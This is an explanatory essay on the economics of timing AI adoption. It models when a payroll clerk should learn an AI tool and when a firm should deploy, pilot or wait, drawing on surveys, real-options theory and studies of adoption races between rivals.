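Surveys of AI's benefits can produce very different results depending on what counts as success, as two studies compared by Benartzi and Puntoni show. In a Wharton survey of about 800 business leaders, roughly 75% reported some benefit, such as faster tasks or better decisions. An MIT study, based on 52 interviews and a survey of 153 leaders, found that only 5% of firms had made gains that showed up in their profits or losses. A firm could truthfully report a benefit and still be among the 95% without such gains. Benartzi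 and Puntoni conclude that executives should act now because catching up will only get harder, but neither study compares firms that started early with firms that waited.

### From faster tasks to profits and national productivity

A faster task may not make the whole job much faster. If AI makes a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast, the job takes

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

of its original time. A programmer who writes code for 30% of the week and becomes twice as fast at it saves 15% of the week. Even if the code took no time at all, the saving would be only 30%. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a developer who still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with other teams. Those parts of the job can even take longer if other people have to deal with more AI output. If one partner can approve 20 tax returns a day, an accountancy firm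 whose staff prepare 30 a day instead of 20 gets a growing pile of returns and no extra income.

Time saved also has to turn into money before it affects profit. The payroll clerk who finishes early may take on more work, check the figures again or go home, and only the first is likely to show in the accounts soon. Even if the firm does more work, it has to pay for the AI, and competition may force it to pass the rest of the gain on to clients. Peck reports an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, which found that revenue per worker and profit margins in the S&P 500 had stayed flat outside the seven largest technology companies.

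Waiting can still lose a firm money when adopters' profits stay flat. Suppose AI saves each accountancy firm that adopts it $50,000 a year, and competition cuts every firm's fee income by the same amount. An adopter makes the same profit as before, while a firm that waited makes $50,000 less. Comparing the adopter's profits before and after would therefore suggest that AI was worth nothing to it.

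The gains are even less likely to be visible in national figures at this stage. Peck notes that AI had no clear effect on overall productivity figures by November 2026. The average gain in the executive survey, 0.29% over three years, is about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too small to pick out of a national figure that also moves with hiring, investment and the business cycle. If the executives' forecast of 1.4% over the next three years is right, AI would add just under half a point a year. That would be easier to see, but economists would still have to separate it from the effects of other changes over the same period.

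## The worker's decision

Whether a payroll clerk should learn an AI product this month depends on a few numbers. The clerk can estimate most of them by trying the product on their own work, and national figures are of little use.

### How many hours a week a tool must save

Suppose the clerk will learn the next tool anyway and must decide only whether to learn today's tool too. Today's tool takes *C* hours to learn and then saves *g* hours a week for *T* weeks, until the next tool replaces it. The next tool takes *C′* hours to learn from scratch, or (1 − τ)*C′* hours if the clerk already knows today's tool.

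By the time the clerk has learned the next tool, starting now has gained them *gT* − *C* − (1 − τ)*C′* hours. Waiting has gained them −*C′*. Starting now is therefore better if

*gT* + τ*C′* > *C*.

The next tool's own savings don't appear because the clerk gets them either way.

If *C* is 40, *C′* is 30, *T* is 26 and τ is 0.5, practice with today's tool saves 15 hours on the next one. To make up the other 25 hours over 26 weeks, today's tool must save more than 0.96 hours a week. If nothing carries over, it must save more than 1.54. The table shows the break-even saving, in hours a week, for other values.

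| Weeks of use | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.08 | 1.92 | 1.23 |
| 26 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 52 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Forty hours is a long time to spend learning a chatbot. If each tool takes ten hours to learn and half of that learning carries over to the next one, learning today's tool breaks even at a saving of less than 12 minutes a week.

The weeks of use start only when the clerk can use the tool well. If the clerk studies for four hours a week, the 40 hours of learning take ten weeks, which leaves 16 weeks of use out of 26. The break-even saving then rises from 0.96 to 1.56 hours a week, unless the tool already helps during the learning period. Learning a worthwhile tool quickly is therefore usually better than learning it slowly.

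Many AI users report savings above these thresholds. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 61% of people who had used AI at work in the previous week thought it had saved them at least an hour, including 30% who thought it had saved at least three. Another 13% reported saving no time or losing some. These people had chosen to use AI and were estimating their own savings, which the programmers in METR's first trial got badly wrong. The survey also didn't measure how long they had spent learning to use it. Someone who learned to use a chatbot in an hour can gain far more time than that by saving 20 minutes a week.

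Some workers can't save time with AI because their employers prohibit it. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that 11% of employed respondents to a November 2025 survey said their employer prohibited AI tools. A clerk at such an employer would spend 40 hours learning the current tool and save only 15 hours on the next one, so they should wait unless they plan to change jobs or can use the tool elsewhere.

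### Trying the tool first

Suppose the clerk doesn't know *g*, and thinks the tool is equally likely to save three hours a week or none. In the good case, learning it puts them 53 hours ahead of where waiting would (78 saved, plus 15 of carry-over, minus 40). In the bad case, it leaves them 25 hours behind. If they learn the tool without checking, they gain 14 hours on average.

They could instead spend four hours trying the tool on real payroll work. If the trial reveals *g*, they learn the tool only in the good case, and their average gain is half of 53 hours, less the four spent on the trial, or 22.5 hours. The trial helps because it removes an even chance of losing 25 hours. Even a 12-hour trial would be slightly better than learning the tool without one.

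A real trial can give the wrong answer. If it is right 80% of the time, whether the tool is good or bad, the average gain drops to 14.7 hours, barely more than without a trial. If it is right less than about 78% of the time, the clerk would do better to skip it and learn the tool. The clerk's impression of having worked faster may not be reliable enough. Timing last month's payroll with and without the tool would be a better test, especially since the clerk already has the correct figures to check the results against.

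### Relearning every time or skipping a generation

Continual reskilling means learning each new tool generation as it arrives. For someone who already uses a tool, the benefit of the next one is only the extra time it saves over the old one. Call this *m* hours a week. Learning the next two generations takes 2(1 − τ)*C′* hours. Skipping the first of them and learning only the second takes (1 − τ₂)*C′*, where τ₂ is the share that carries over across two generations. Skipping is better if

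*mT* < [2(1 − τ) − (1 − τ₂)] · *C′*.

Suppose each generation lasts 26 weeks and takes 30 hours to learn from scratch. If half the learning carries over to the next generation and a quarter to the one after, skipping the next generation saves 7.5 hours of learning. The clerk should skip it if it would save less than 17 extra minutes a week. If nothing carries over, skipping saves 30 hours, and the new tool has to save at least 69 extra minutes a week to be worth learning. Both thresholds double if a new generation arrives every 13 weeks.

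Skipping a generation is pointless if too little of the clerk's knowledge carries over. If half the learning carries over one generation but none carries over two, the clerk spends 30 hours learning either way, and skipping only loses the use of the better tool in the meantime. Skipping is also less attractive if the developer withdraws the old tool, because the clerk then loses the whole weekly saving while waiting, not just the extra saving from the better tool.

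Continual reskilling can even be worse than working without AI. If each new tool generation takes 15 hours to learn after the carry-over, it must save at least 0.58 hours a week to break even when it lasts 26 weeks, and 2.5 hours a week when it lasts only six. Few people need to relearn that often, however. A chatbot that gets a new model overnight but works the same way is still the same tool generation for the clerk.

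### How long the skill will be useful

The break-even rule covers one change of tool, but skills such as checking AI output may last through many. To value them, let *g* now be the yearly gain. If the clerk never retires, the skill's total value today is

*g*/(*r* + δ + *h*),

where *r* is the discount rate, δ is the depreciation rate and *h* is the yearly chance that AI takes over the whole task, leaving the clerk nothing to use the skill on. The three rates add up because each reduces the expected gain by a constant proportion every year. A gain of 50 hours a year is worth 500 hours if the rates add up to 10%, and 100 hours if they add up to 50%.

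Forecasters disagree widely about *h*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals by 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. In spring 2026, members of the forecasting group Sentinel gave median dates between 2028 and 2050 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The middle of those dates was 2031, but Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the group had moved it to about 2028.

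The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) considered a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

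If *h* is constant, there is an even chance of automation within ln 2/*h* years, so each date implies a value for *h*. The table applies these values to two skills that each save 50 hours a year, with a discount rate of 5%. The lasting skill loses 5% of its value a year, and the tool-specific skill has a half-life of about one year.

| Even chance of automation by | *h* | Value of lasting skill | Value of tool-specific skill |
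|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0.03 | 385 hours | 64 hours |
| End of 2028 | 0.35 | 111 hours | 45 hours |
| Start of 2028 | 0.65 | 67 hours | 36 hours |

The disagreement matters most for long training. A 300-hour course in a lasting skill is worthwhile only if the 2050 date is about right. Forty hours on the same skill would be worthwhile for any of these dates, and 40 hours on the tool-specific skill would be worthwhile for all but the earliest.

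An early expected date for automation is also a poor reason to wait. If *h* is 0.65, AI has a 48% chance of taking over the task within a year, so a clerk who waits that long may never use the skill. People who expect automation soon should avoid expensive training, but they have more reason than others to start using cheap tools now.

These forecasts are not about payroll. AI might take over a clerk's routine calculations long before it outperforms professionals at everything, or an employer might take years to install a system that could already do the job. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it is low at first and rises later, the gains of the next few months are safer than the table shows.

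Automating one task may also create others. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants and office clerks. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks the workers reported involved checking AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules. A clerk who can check an automated payroll may therefore still use that skill after they no longer do the calculations themselves.

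### Workers near retirement and new entrants

A worker who will retire in *N* years gets only a share of these values, equal to

1 − e^(−(*r* + δ + *h*)*N*).

With *h* at 0.03, a clerk three years from retirement gets 124 hours from the lasting skill instead of 385. The same clerk gets 58 hours from the tool-specific skill, compared with 64 for someone who never retires, because most of that skill's value would have disappeared within three years anyway. Approaching retirement is therefore a good reason to avoid a long course but only a weak reason to avoid a chatbot. Retirement matters more to someone who will leave before the next tool arrives, because nothing they learn will carry over to it. Their break-even saving in the first example is 1.54 hours a week instead of 0.96.

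Older workers use AI somewhat less. In the U.S. Census Bureau survey, 26% of AI users under 50 had used it every day of the previous week, compared with 20% of older users.

New entrants have the most years to use a lasting skill, but they also have the most to learn about the work. That makes it risky for them to hand AI the tasks they would learn from, as some of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports that US entry-level jobs exposed to AI are seven times as likely as others to require traditionally senior skills, such as judgement and leadership. If that is right, learning to judge a chatbot's answers is more valuable to an entrant than learning to use one.

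Entrants may also find fewer openings. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) theorize that firms that adopt generative AI need fewer junior staff. Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the decline. Entrants therefore can't assume that avoiding firms that use AI will protect them.

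### Education as an option

Economists have also applied real-options theory to a much larger commitment, a university degree. Jacobs (2007), in *Real options and human capital investment*, considers someone who can enrol now or work for a year and decide then. The cost *I*, made up of tuition and lost wages, is sunk. The degree initially pays *R* a year. After a year, that return either rises, with probability *q*, or falls by a fraction *f*, and then stays the same forever. Leaving out taxes and subsidies, the person should enrol immediately only if *R* exceeds

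*R\** = [(1 + *r* − *q*)/(*r* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))] · *rI*/(1 + *r*).

Suppose the degree costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and the degree's annual return is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount. If the student cannot wait, the degree needs to pay about $4,800 a year to be worth its cost. A student who can wait should enrol at once only if the degree pays more than $8,700 a year when the return could fall by half, or $17,500 when it could fall by 80%.

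The formula doesn't include the size of the possible rise, just as the hurdle for the accountancy firm's tax-question system didn't depend on the size of the good outcome. Jacobs calls this the "bad news principle".

Most school leavers who go to university enrol straight away. Jacobs argues that this is consistent with the theory if degrees pay enough to compensate for giving up the option to wait. It could also mean that students don't consider that option.

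The case for waiting is much weaker for an AI product that takes 40 hours to learn. In the model, a student who waits a year still has an endless career in which to earn the return. A clerk who waits 26 weeks to find out whether a tool is good may find that its replacement has just come out. The clerk would also lose far less if the tool turned out to be bad, and can learn most of what they need to know by using it for an afternoon.

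Jacobs also discusses earlier models in which education comes in stages and each stage gives the student the option to continue. People may then accept a low return on the first stage. If they can learn their own ability only by starting, starting may be worthwhile even when the expected return is negative. The carry-over share has a similar effect, since today's AI tool can be worth learning partly for what it makes easier later.

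### What employers pay for AI skills

Job advertisements suggest that AI skills are very valuable. In *Pay and Beyond*, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025) analysed about ten million US advertisements from 2018 to 2025. By 2025, nearly 3.5% asked for AI skills, and those jobs offered almost 30% more pay than jobs in the same industry and state with similar education and experience requirements. PwC puts the average premium at 62%, based on more than a billion advertisements.

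A payroll clerk who learns to use a chatbot should not expect a pay premium that large. Castaneda and colleagues counted a job as an AI job if its advertisement mentioned at least one of 279 AI and machine-learning skills, so the group includes people who build AI systems. Their pay comparison doesn't adjust for occupation, so it partly compares a bank's machine-learning engineers with its other graduates. Only about 36% of the advertisements gave a salary, and none show what the successful applicant was paid or could do. Castaneda and colleagues also cite much smaller British premiums of 5.8% for digital skills within the same role and about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills.

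Pay for an occupation can fall even as employers seek AI skills. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared US occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI with those at the 10th. Greater exposure was associated with a 4.9% decline in wages, and with a 10.8% decline in starting wages in a second dataset, but with no detectable change in employment. As with the architects, a worker can't avoid an occupation-wide fall in pay by refusing to use the new tools. The comparison doesn't show whether AI users in those occupations did better than colleagues who didn't use AI.

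### Separating the skill from the worker

Suppose AI users earn $60,000 a year and otherwise similar non-users earn $55,000. If the same two groups earned $54,000 and $49,000 before chatbots existed, AI did not cause the $5,000 gap, because the gap was already there and both groups have since gained $6,000.

Humlum and Vestergaard made this kind of comparison with Danish tax records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbot users already earned more before the launch, and their pay didn't grow any faster afterwards. The estimates rule out an average effect on pay of more than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily, reported large time savings or worked for employers that had invested in the tools, taking each group separately. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the study, reports that 98% of users say chatbots have had no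 effect on their earnings.

Workers who changed occupation are a possible exception. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have moved, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Part of this difference may come from moving to a better job, and non-users who moved might have gained in the same way. The data also end before AI agents became common, so users of current tools may be doing better.

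Sending employers fictitious job applications is another way to separate the effect of a skill from other differences between workers. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 such applications in the UK in 2021. The CVs for each type of job were identical, except that a randomly chosen half listed AI skills and an online AI course. About 8.8% of the applications with AI skills led to an interview invitation, compared with 7.3% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

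The experiment was too small to detect an improvement of less than about four percentage points, though an improvement that small would still matter to a job seeker. In marketing, 16 of 100 applications with AI skills led to an invitation, compared with seven of 100 without. In finance and accounting, the figures were three of 95 with AI skills and three of 94 without. With so few invitations in each group, the marketing result could be due to chance. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and one of the skills on the CVs was IBM Watson, which few applicants would list today.

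*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) reports a similar experiment in England with the opposite result. According to CIO Dive, graduates who listed business-related AI studies were far more likely to be offered interviews, and the interviews were for better-paid jobs. Employers may take AI studied as part of a degree more seriously than a few lines about software and an online course. If so, the applicant has to study for much more than 40 hours to get the benefit.

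Even these experiments can't measure what the skill itself is worth to an employer. Firpo and colleagues showed the CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, who thought the applicants with AI skills also had better digital and cognitive skills in general, but weaker social skills. An employer may therefore invite someone to interview because an AI course suggests that they are bright. To isolate the skill's value, researchers have to choose at random who receives training. Ali et al. (2026) registered a trial in August, *AI Integration in Hiring*, that does this with job applicants and then follows their performance at work.

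### Who does the learning and who gets the hours

The break-even rule counts every hour saved as a gain to the clerk, but the employer may get most of those hours. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent at least some of the saved time on other work tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Suppose the clerk learns the tool in the evenings and keeps only a tenth of the time it saves. The tool then has to save 9.6 hours a week, rather than 0.96, for the clerk to break even. A clerk who keeps none of the time needs another reason to learn the tool, such as easier work or a better chance of keeping the job.

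If the clerk learns during paid hours, they risk almost nothing, and the employer has to decide whether 40 hours of training is worth the wages. For many workers, whether the training time is paid matters more than how long the tool will last or how much of the learning carries over to later tools.

Employers have a reason not to pay for AI training. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1964 that a firm gains little from paying for skills its staff can take to a competitor, and using a widely sold chatbot is such a skill. In the New York Fed survey, 38% of employed people said AI training was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any.

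The survey also asked people without such training how much pay they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered it. The average was 11.4%, but 61% would give up nothing. A full-time worker earns 11.4% of a year's pay in more than 200 hours, which is hard to justify for a skill that takes 40 hours to learn. The question was hypothetical, and a minority of very high answers probably accounts for much of the average. People who already had access to training wanted 24.2% more pay, on average, to move to a job without it. Liberty Street Economics suggests that people dislike losing a benefit, and that firms may offer training mainly in jobs where AI is more useful.

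### Whether latecomers can simply catch up

As AI tools become easier to use, waiting may seem to have no lasting drawback, because somebody who ignores today's product could start with a better one next year and learn it in an afternoon. The image-generation experiment, in which people wrote good prompts for a new model within minutes, supports the idea that a new tool can be learned this quickly. If the next tool took no time to learn, practice with today's tool could not reduce that time, and the break-even saving in the first example would rise from 0.96 to 1.54 hours a week.

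A latecomer who catches up has still lost the hours that the tools could have saved in the meantime. Today's tools are also easier to learn than last year's, so they need to save less time to be worth learning now. If the present tool and the next each take five hours to learn and half of that learning carries over, the present one has to save only six minutes a week. Easier tools favour waiting only if the improvement is still to come, as when a product that takes 40 hours to learn today will have a successor that takes two.

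Early users may keep an advantage in skills that take longer to learn, such as delegating to agents. But once everyone else has caught up, employers have no reason to pay early users more for skills that people can learn in an afternoon. A clerk who would benefit from the saved hours should therefore start soon, while one who only hopes for a lasting rise in pay has little reason to hurry.

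## The firm's decision

Unlike a single clerk, a firm can have a few employees learn an AI tool before it decides for everyone else. Its rivals may win its clients by starting sooner, or they may fail first and show it what to avoid. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the source of the growth and discount rates for the investment thresholds given earlier, also has a simpler model in which a firm chooses between deploying a system now, running a pilot, and waiting.

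### Deploying, piloting and waiting

In this model, an AI system earns a firm *A* · *k* · *m* per period, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the firm's own capability, and *m* is the frontier, or how good the best available AI is for its price. Capability includes things like tidy data and staff who can check the output. Because *k* and *m* are multiplied, a better AI system is worth more to a firm that knows how to use it.

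There are two dates, today and a later one. The frontier is *m*₀ today and *M* at the later date. The firm knows only the average of *M*, written E[*M*]. A dollar at the later date is worth δ dollars today.

A firm that deploys now pays a sunk cost *I*, starts earning, and raises its capability by *d* through practice. Its system then captures only part of the later progress. That part is the upgrade share, ρ, the fraction of later frontier progress that an installed system captures without a new sunk cost. It is close to 1 for a chatbot subscription whose provider keeps replacing the model, and close to 0 for software written around the quirks of one model. Deploying is worth

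*Akm*₀ − *I* + δ*A*(*k* + *d*)[*m*₀ + ρ(E[*M*] − *m*₀)].

A firm that waits pays nothing today. It sees *M* and deploys only if the system will earn more than *I*, so waiting is worth

δ · E[max(*AkM* − *I*, 0)].

A pilot costs *p* and earns nothing directly, but it raises the firm's capability by ℓ before the same decision. Its value is

−*p* + δ · E[max(*A*(*k* + ℓ)*M* − *I*, 0)].

Tewari illustrates the model with *A* = 1, *k* = 0.8, *m*₀ = 1, *I* = 2, δ = 0.95, *d* = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and *p* = 0.12. Suppose the expected frontier is 1.8 and the upgrade share is 0.2. A firm that deploys now pays 2 and immediately earns 0.8. Practice raises its capability to 1 and its system's effective frontier rises to 1.16, so it later earns 1.16, which is worth 1.102 today. The net value of deploying now is −0.098.

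If the firm waits, its capability stays at 0.8, and deploying later is worthwhile only if the frontier reaches 2.5. Under the skewed distribution that Tewari assumes for progress, the chance of that is about 5%, so waiting is worth 0.014. After a pilot, the firm's capability is 1.2 and the frontier has to reach 1.67, which has a 57% chance. The option to deploy later is then worth 0.237 today, or 0.117 after paying for the pilot. This is more than waiting is worth, so the firm should run the pilot.

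Deploying now becomes the better choice if the system is easy to upgrade. With an upgrade share of 0.8, deploying now is worth 0.358, three times as much as the pilot. The two choices are worth the same at an upgrade share of about 0.48.

### Why faster progress can delay a deployment

The table adds a faster rate of progress and a middling upgrade share, using the same formulas.

| Expected frontier | Upgrade share | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
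|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.206 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.548 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A firm with an upgrade share of 0.6 should deploy at once if it expects a frontier of 1.8. If it expects 2.4, it should run a pilot first, even though deploying now is more than twice as valuable as it was at 1.8. An installed system captures only 60% of the extra progress, while a firm that has run a pilot captures all of it if it later deploys. That firm's higher capability also makes each unit of progress worth more.

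Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. If the frontier's average stays at 1.8 but Tewari's measure of its spread doubles, the pilot's value rises from 0.117 to 0.252 and the value of waiting rises from 0.014 to 0.101. The value of deploying now doesn't change, as with the tax-question system.

A pilot is therefore worth its cost only if the firm can still use what it learns after newer models arrive. Tewari recommends using pilots to answer questions that will still matter then, such as whether the firm can lawfully use its data, which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure quality. A polished demonstration built on one model's current interface may impress the partners but teach them nothing they can use a year later.

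### What the model assumes

The case for pilots depends heavily on the assumption that a pilot raises capability more than full deployment does. In Tewari's example the gains are 0.4 and 0.2, although Tewari accepts that a firm may learn more from deployment because it involves real working conditions. If the two gains are swapped, the ranking in the first row of the table reverses, with deploying worth 0.122, waiting still worth 0.014 and the pilot worth −0.045. A firm should therefore ask what it would learn from a pilot that it would not learn from ordinary use.

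Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the possible outcomes and did not estimate them from any firm's records. The model has only two periods, so a system installed at the second date has one period to earn back its cost. The model therefore probably understates the value of waiting and of pilots for systems that would last for years. It also treats what a firm learns from a pilot as certain, but many firms run pilots because they don't know whether the system will work at all.

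The model also assumes that a higher upgrade share costs nothing. In practice, software that can switch between AI models takes more work to design and may run more slowly. In the first example, raising the upgrade share from 0.2 to 0.8 would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.241, or 12%, to the cost of deployment. If it added more, the firm would do better with the pilot.

Tewari's employer invests in AI and business software, and the paper discloses that Tewari may hold investments that its themes could affect. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of examples, but not to doubt the algebra, which anyone can check.

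The last important omission is competition. Tewari allows for it only by subtracting a fixed loss from the value of waiting or piloting. In the fifth row of the table, the firm should skip the pilot if the delay would cost it more than 0.178 in lost business. But the size of that loss depends on what rivals do, and they face the same choice.

### Racing a rival

Reinganum (1981) studied this problem in *On the diffusion of new technology*, which considers two firms that hear about a cost-saving technology at the same time. The first to adopt takes profit from the other, but adoption becomes cheaper for a firm that waits.

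Suppose two payroll companies each make $100,000 a year. If only one installs an AI system, it makes $190,000 a year and its rival makes $80,000. If both install it, each makes $110,000. Installation costs $400,000 today, the price halves every year, and the discount rate is 10%.

In Reinganum's model, each firm must fix its adoption date at the start. The two payroll companies are identical, but one then installs the system after 22 months and the other after 41. The first company gains 90 a year by installing, so it accepts a fairly high price. The second gains only 30 a year because its rival already has the system, so it waits for a lower price. Compared with a world without the technology, the first gains 86 in today's money and the second gains 20.

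Real firms can rarely commit to a date in advance. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) assumes that each firm sees the other's move and can respond at once. If one company plans to install after 22 months, the other does better by installing slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. This continues until being first is no better than being second. In the example, the first installation happens after four months, at a price of 319 instead of 114, and the second still happens after 41 months. Each company ends up about 7 worse off than if nobody had invented the system.

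A firm that joins such a race may therefore be making the best available choice and still gain nothing from AI. But Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that if a firm gains little by moving ahead of its rival, both may adopt late, at the date that suits them best.

Firms may have to race to adopt each new AI tool. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) models two firms that can adopt repeatedly as a technology improves. If they compete on price with interchangeable products, the same firm makes every adoption, and the expense uses up all its profit. This result may not hold under other kinds of competition.

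### Letting a rival go first

A firm that is unsure whether a system works may prefer to let a rival test it first. Mariotti's *Unused Innovations* (1992), described earlier, models this situation, in which a good technology may never be adopted by anyone. In the model, each firm also becomes less likely to adopt in any given period as the number of firms grows. An accountancy firm with 50 competitors can reasonably hope that one of them will try the new system first, but so can each of its competitors.

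In *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, Frick and Ishii (2024) modelled consumers who know that they can learn by waiting. An earlier version of the paper showed that more opportunities to learn from others can slow both adoption and learning, because more people wait and fewer produce the experience that others could learn from.

Hoppe combined the two situations in a model where the first adoption reveals whether a technology is any good. The firms race to adopt first if success is likely enough; otherwise they wait, and the second to adopt does better because it avoids the risk. A slight fall in the chance of success can therefore raise both firms' expected profits by ending a wasteful race.

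The table lists market features that favour each kind of behaviour in these models.

| Firms are more likely to race if | Firms are more likely to wait if |
|---|---|
| The first user can take many customers from its rivals | Being first brings in little extra business |
| The system will almost certainly work | It may fail, and rivals will see the result |
| Each firm can quickly see and answer a rival's move | Firms don't know how capable their rivals are |
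| A new product gets better simply with time | Making it better takes heavy spending on development |

The last row comes from models of firms launching products. If quality improves at no expense, launching first for a few years without competition is worth more than launching a better product later. If each firm has to pay for the improvements, the first to launch has to sell an inferior product, and the second can gain the advantage.

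By these criteria, a company that handles routine payroll at advertised prices has more reason to hurry than an accountancy firm whose clients have used it for 20 years. Firms also have little reason to hurry to adopt a subscription tool that any competitor can buy, because the first user gets only a short lead.

The evidence for these theories is mixed. Hoppe describes a study of US newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a newspaper was less likely to install offset presses if its only local rival had closed. This fits the idea that rivals race to adopt. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in the UK found little sign that a firm's timing depended on how many others had already adopted them.

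In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms to test how competitors' adoption affects a firm's own plans. They asked each firm how many of its competitors used AI and robots, then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figures. Firms had underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points on average. Learning the true figures raised the share of firms planning to adopt robots by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI.

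The experiment could have missed a modest effect on AI, and it measured intentions, not purchases. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may react more cautiously to news about AI because many AI users are still experimenting. Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2023) offer a more specific explanation. In their study, firms tended to follow one another in adopting AI, but less so when they were unsure what to use it for. A rival's example is of limited help to a firm that can't tell which of its own tasks the rival's system would suit.

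### Whether late adopters can catch up

The best-known warnings against waiting date from 2018. In *Why Companies That Wait to Adopt AI May Never Catch Up*, first published in Harvard Business Review that year, Mahidhar and Davenport (2019) criticised companies that planned to be "fast followers". They conceded that this strategy had worked with most information technologies, but argued that AI systems took a long time to develop, with few shortcuts. According to FinTech Weekly's extract from the article, they expected early adopters to have lower costs, better performance and a considerable share of the market by the time a latecomer was ready.

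MIT Sloan Management Review's *Wait-and-See Could Be a Costly AI Strategy*, also from 2018, described a McKinsey Global Institute simulation based on more than 400 uses of AI in 19 industries. In the simulation, companies that adopted a full range of AI technologies within five years doubled their normal profits by 2030, largely at their competitors' expense. About half of all companies would wait until it was too late to recover the investment. Most of the others needed to start using AI on a large scale within three years.

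That three-year period ended in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Companies that had done nothing could then rent language tools that had not been available to the early adopters of 2018. The simulation also relied partly on companies' stated plans, and early adopters attributed about half of their expected extra profit growth to business they would take from competitors. There is little evidence so far of competitors losing out, since most of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on their firms.

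The 2018 articles may still be right about some kinds of preparation. A company that tidied its data in 2018 could use the same data with a language model in 2023, whereas one that spent the money on training its own text classifier probably had to replace the classifier. Ford was one of Mahidhar and Davenport's examples of aggressive adopters, and its later trouble with automated quality systems shows that starting early doesn't guarantee smooth adoption. MIT Sloan Management Review accepted that waiting can be the winning strategy where competition is weak, as it once was with banks' cash machines.

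Recent studies have mostly compared firms that use AI with firms that don't. As with workers, the main difficulty is selection, because the firms that use AI may already have been doing better. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use in organisations, found that the earliest adopters among US public companies were larger and more highly valued than other firms, and had more of their capital in things like software and know-how.

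*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 US banks and similar institutions, compares each bank that adopted generative AI with a weighted group of similar banks over time. In this comparison, adoption appeared to reduce return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. That is a very large drop for a bank, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. A simple comparison of adopters with other banks is misleading because it shows adopters performing better. The study also covers only the first few years, when banks were paying to install the technology.

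Other studies that try to deal with selection find gains:

| Firms | Estimated effect of adopting AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European firms | Output per worker 4% higher, mainly in medium and large firms | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Italian firms | Higher profitability and output per worker | Italian study |
| Colombian manufacturers, 2016–2019 | Output per worker up 16% in total compared with similar firms | Duran-Vanegas |

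*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that firms also needed to invest in software, data or training to get the full benefit of AI. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms, which removes fixed differences between the two groups but not differences in their trends. Duran-Vanegas, in *Early AI Adoption and Firm Productivity Growth in a Middle-Income Economy*, went further by weighting the non-adopters so that their earlier productivity growth matched the adopters'. Even so, adopters may have made other changes in the same year that raised productivity, such as hiring a better manager.

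The pattern is less clear among large American companies. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model score companies' annual legal filings from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI built into the whole business). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Profit margins dipped and then rose with deeper adoption, but revenue per employee was no higher. Yu and colleagues do not claim that adoption caused these differences. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 were technology companies, many of which sell AI as well as use it.

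Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as AI. The Colombian manufacturers in 2016, for example, were not using chatbots. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) points out that some data measure the invention of AI, some its use, and some only what investors think a firm is doing.

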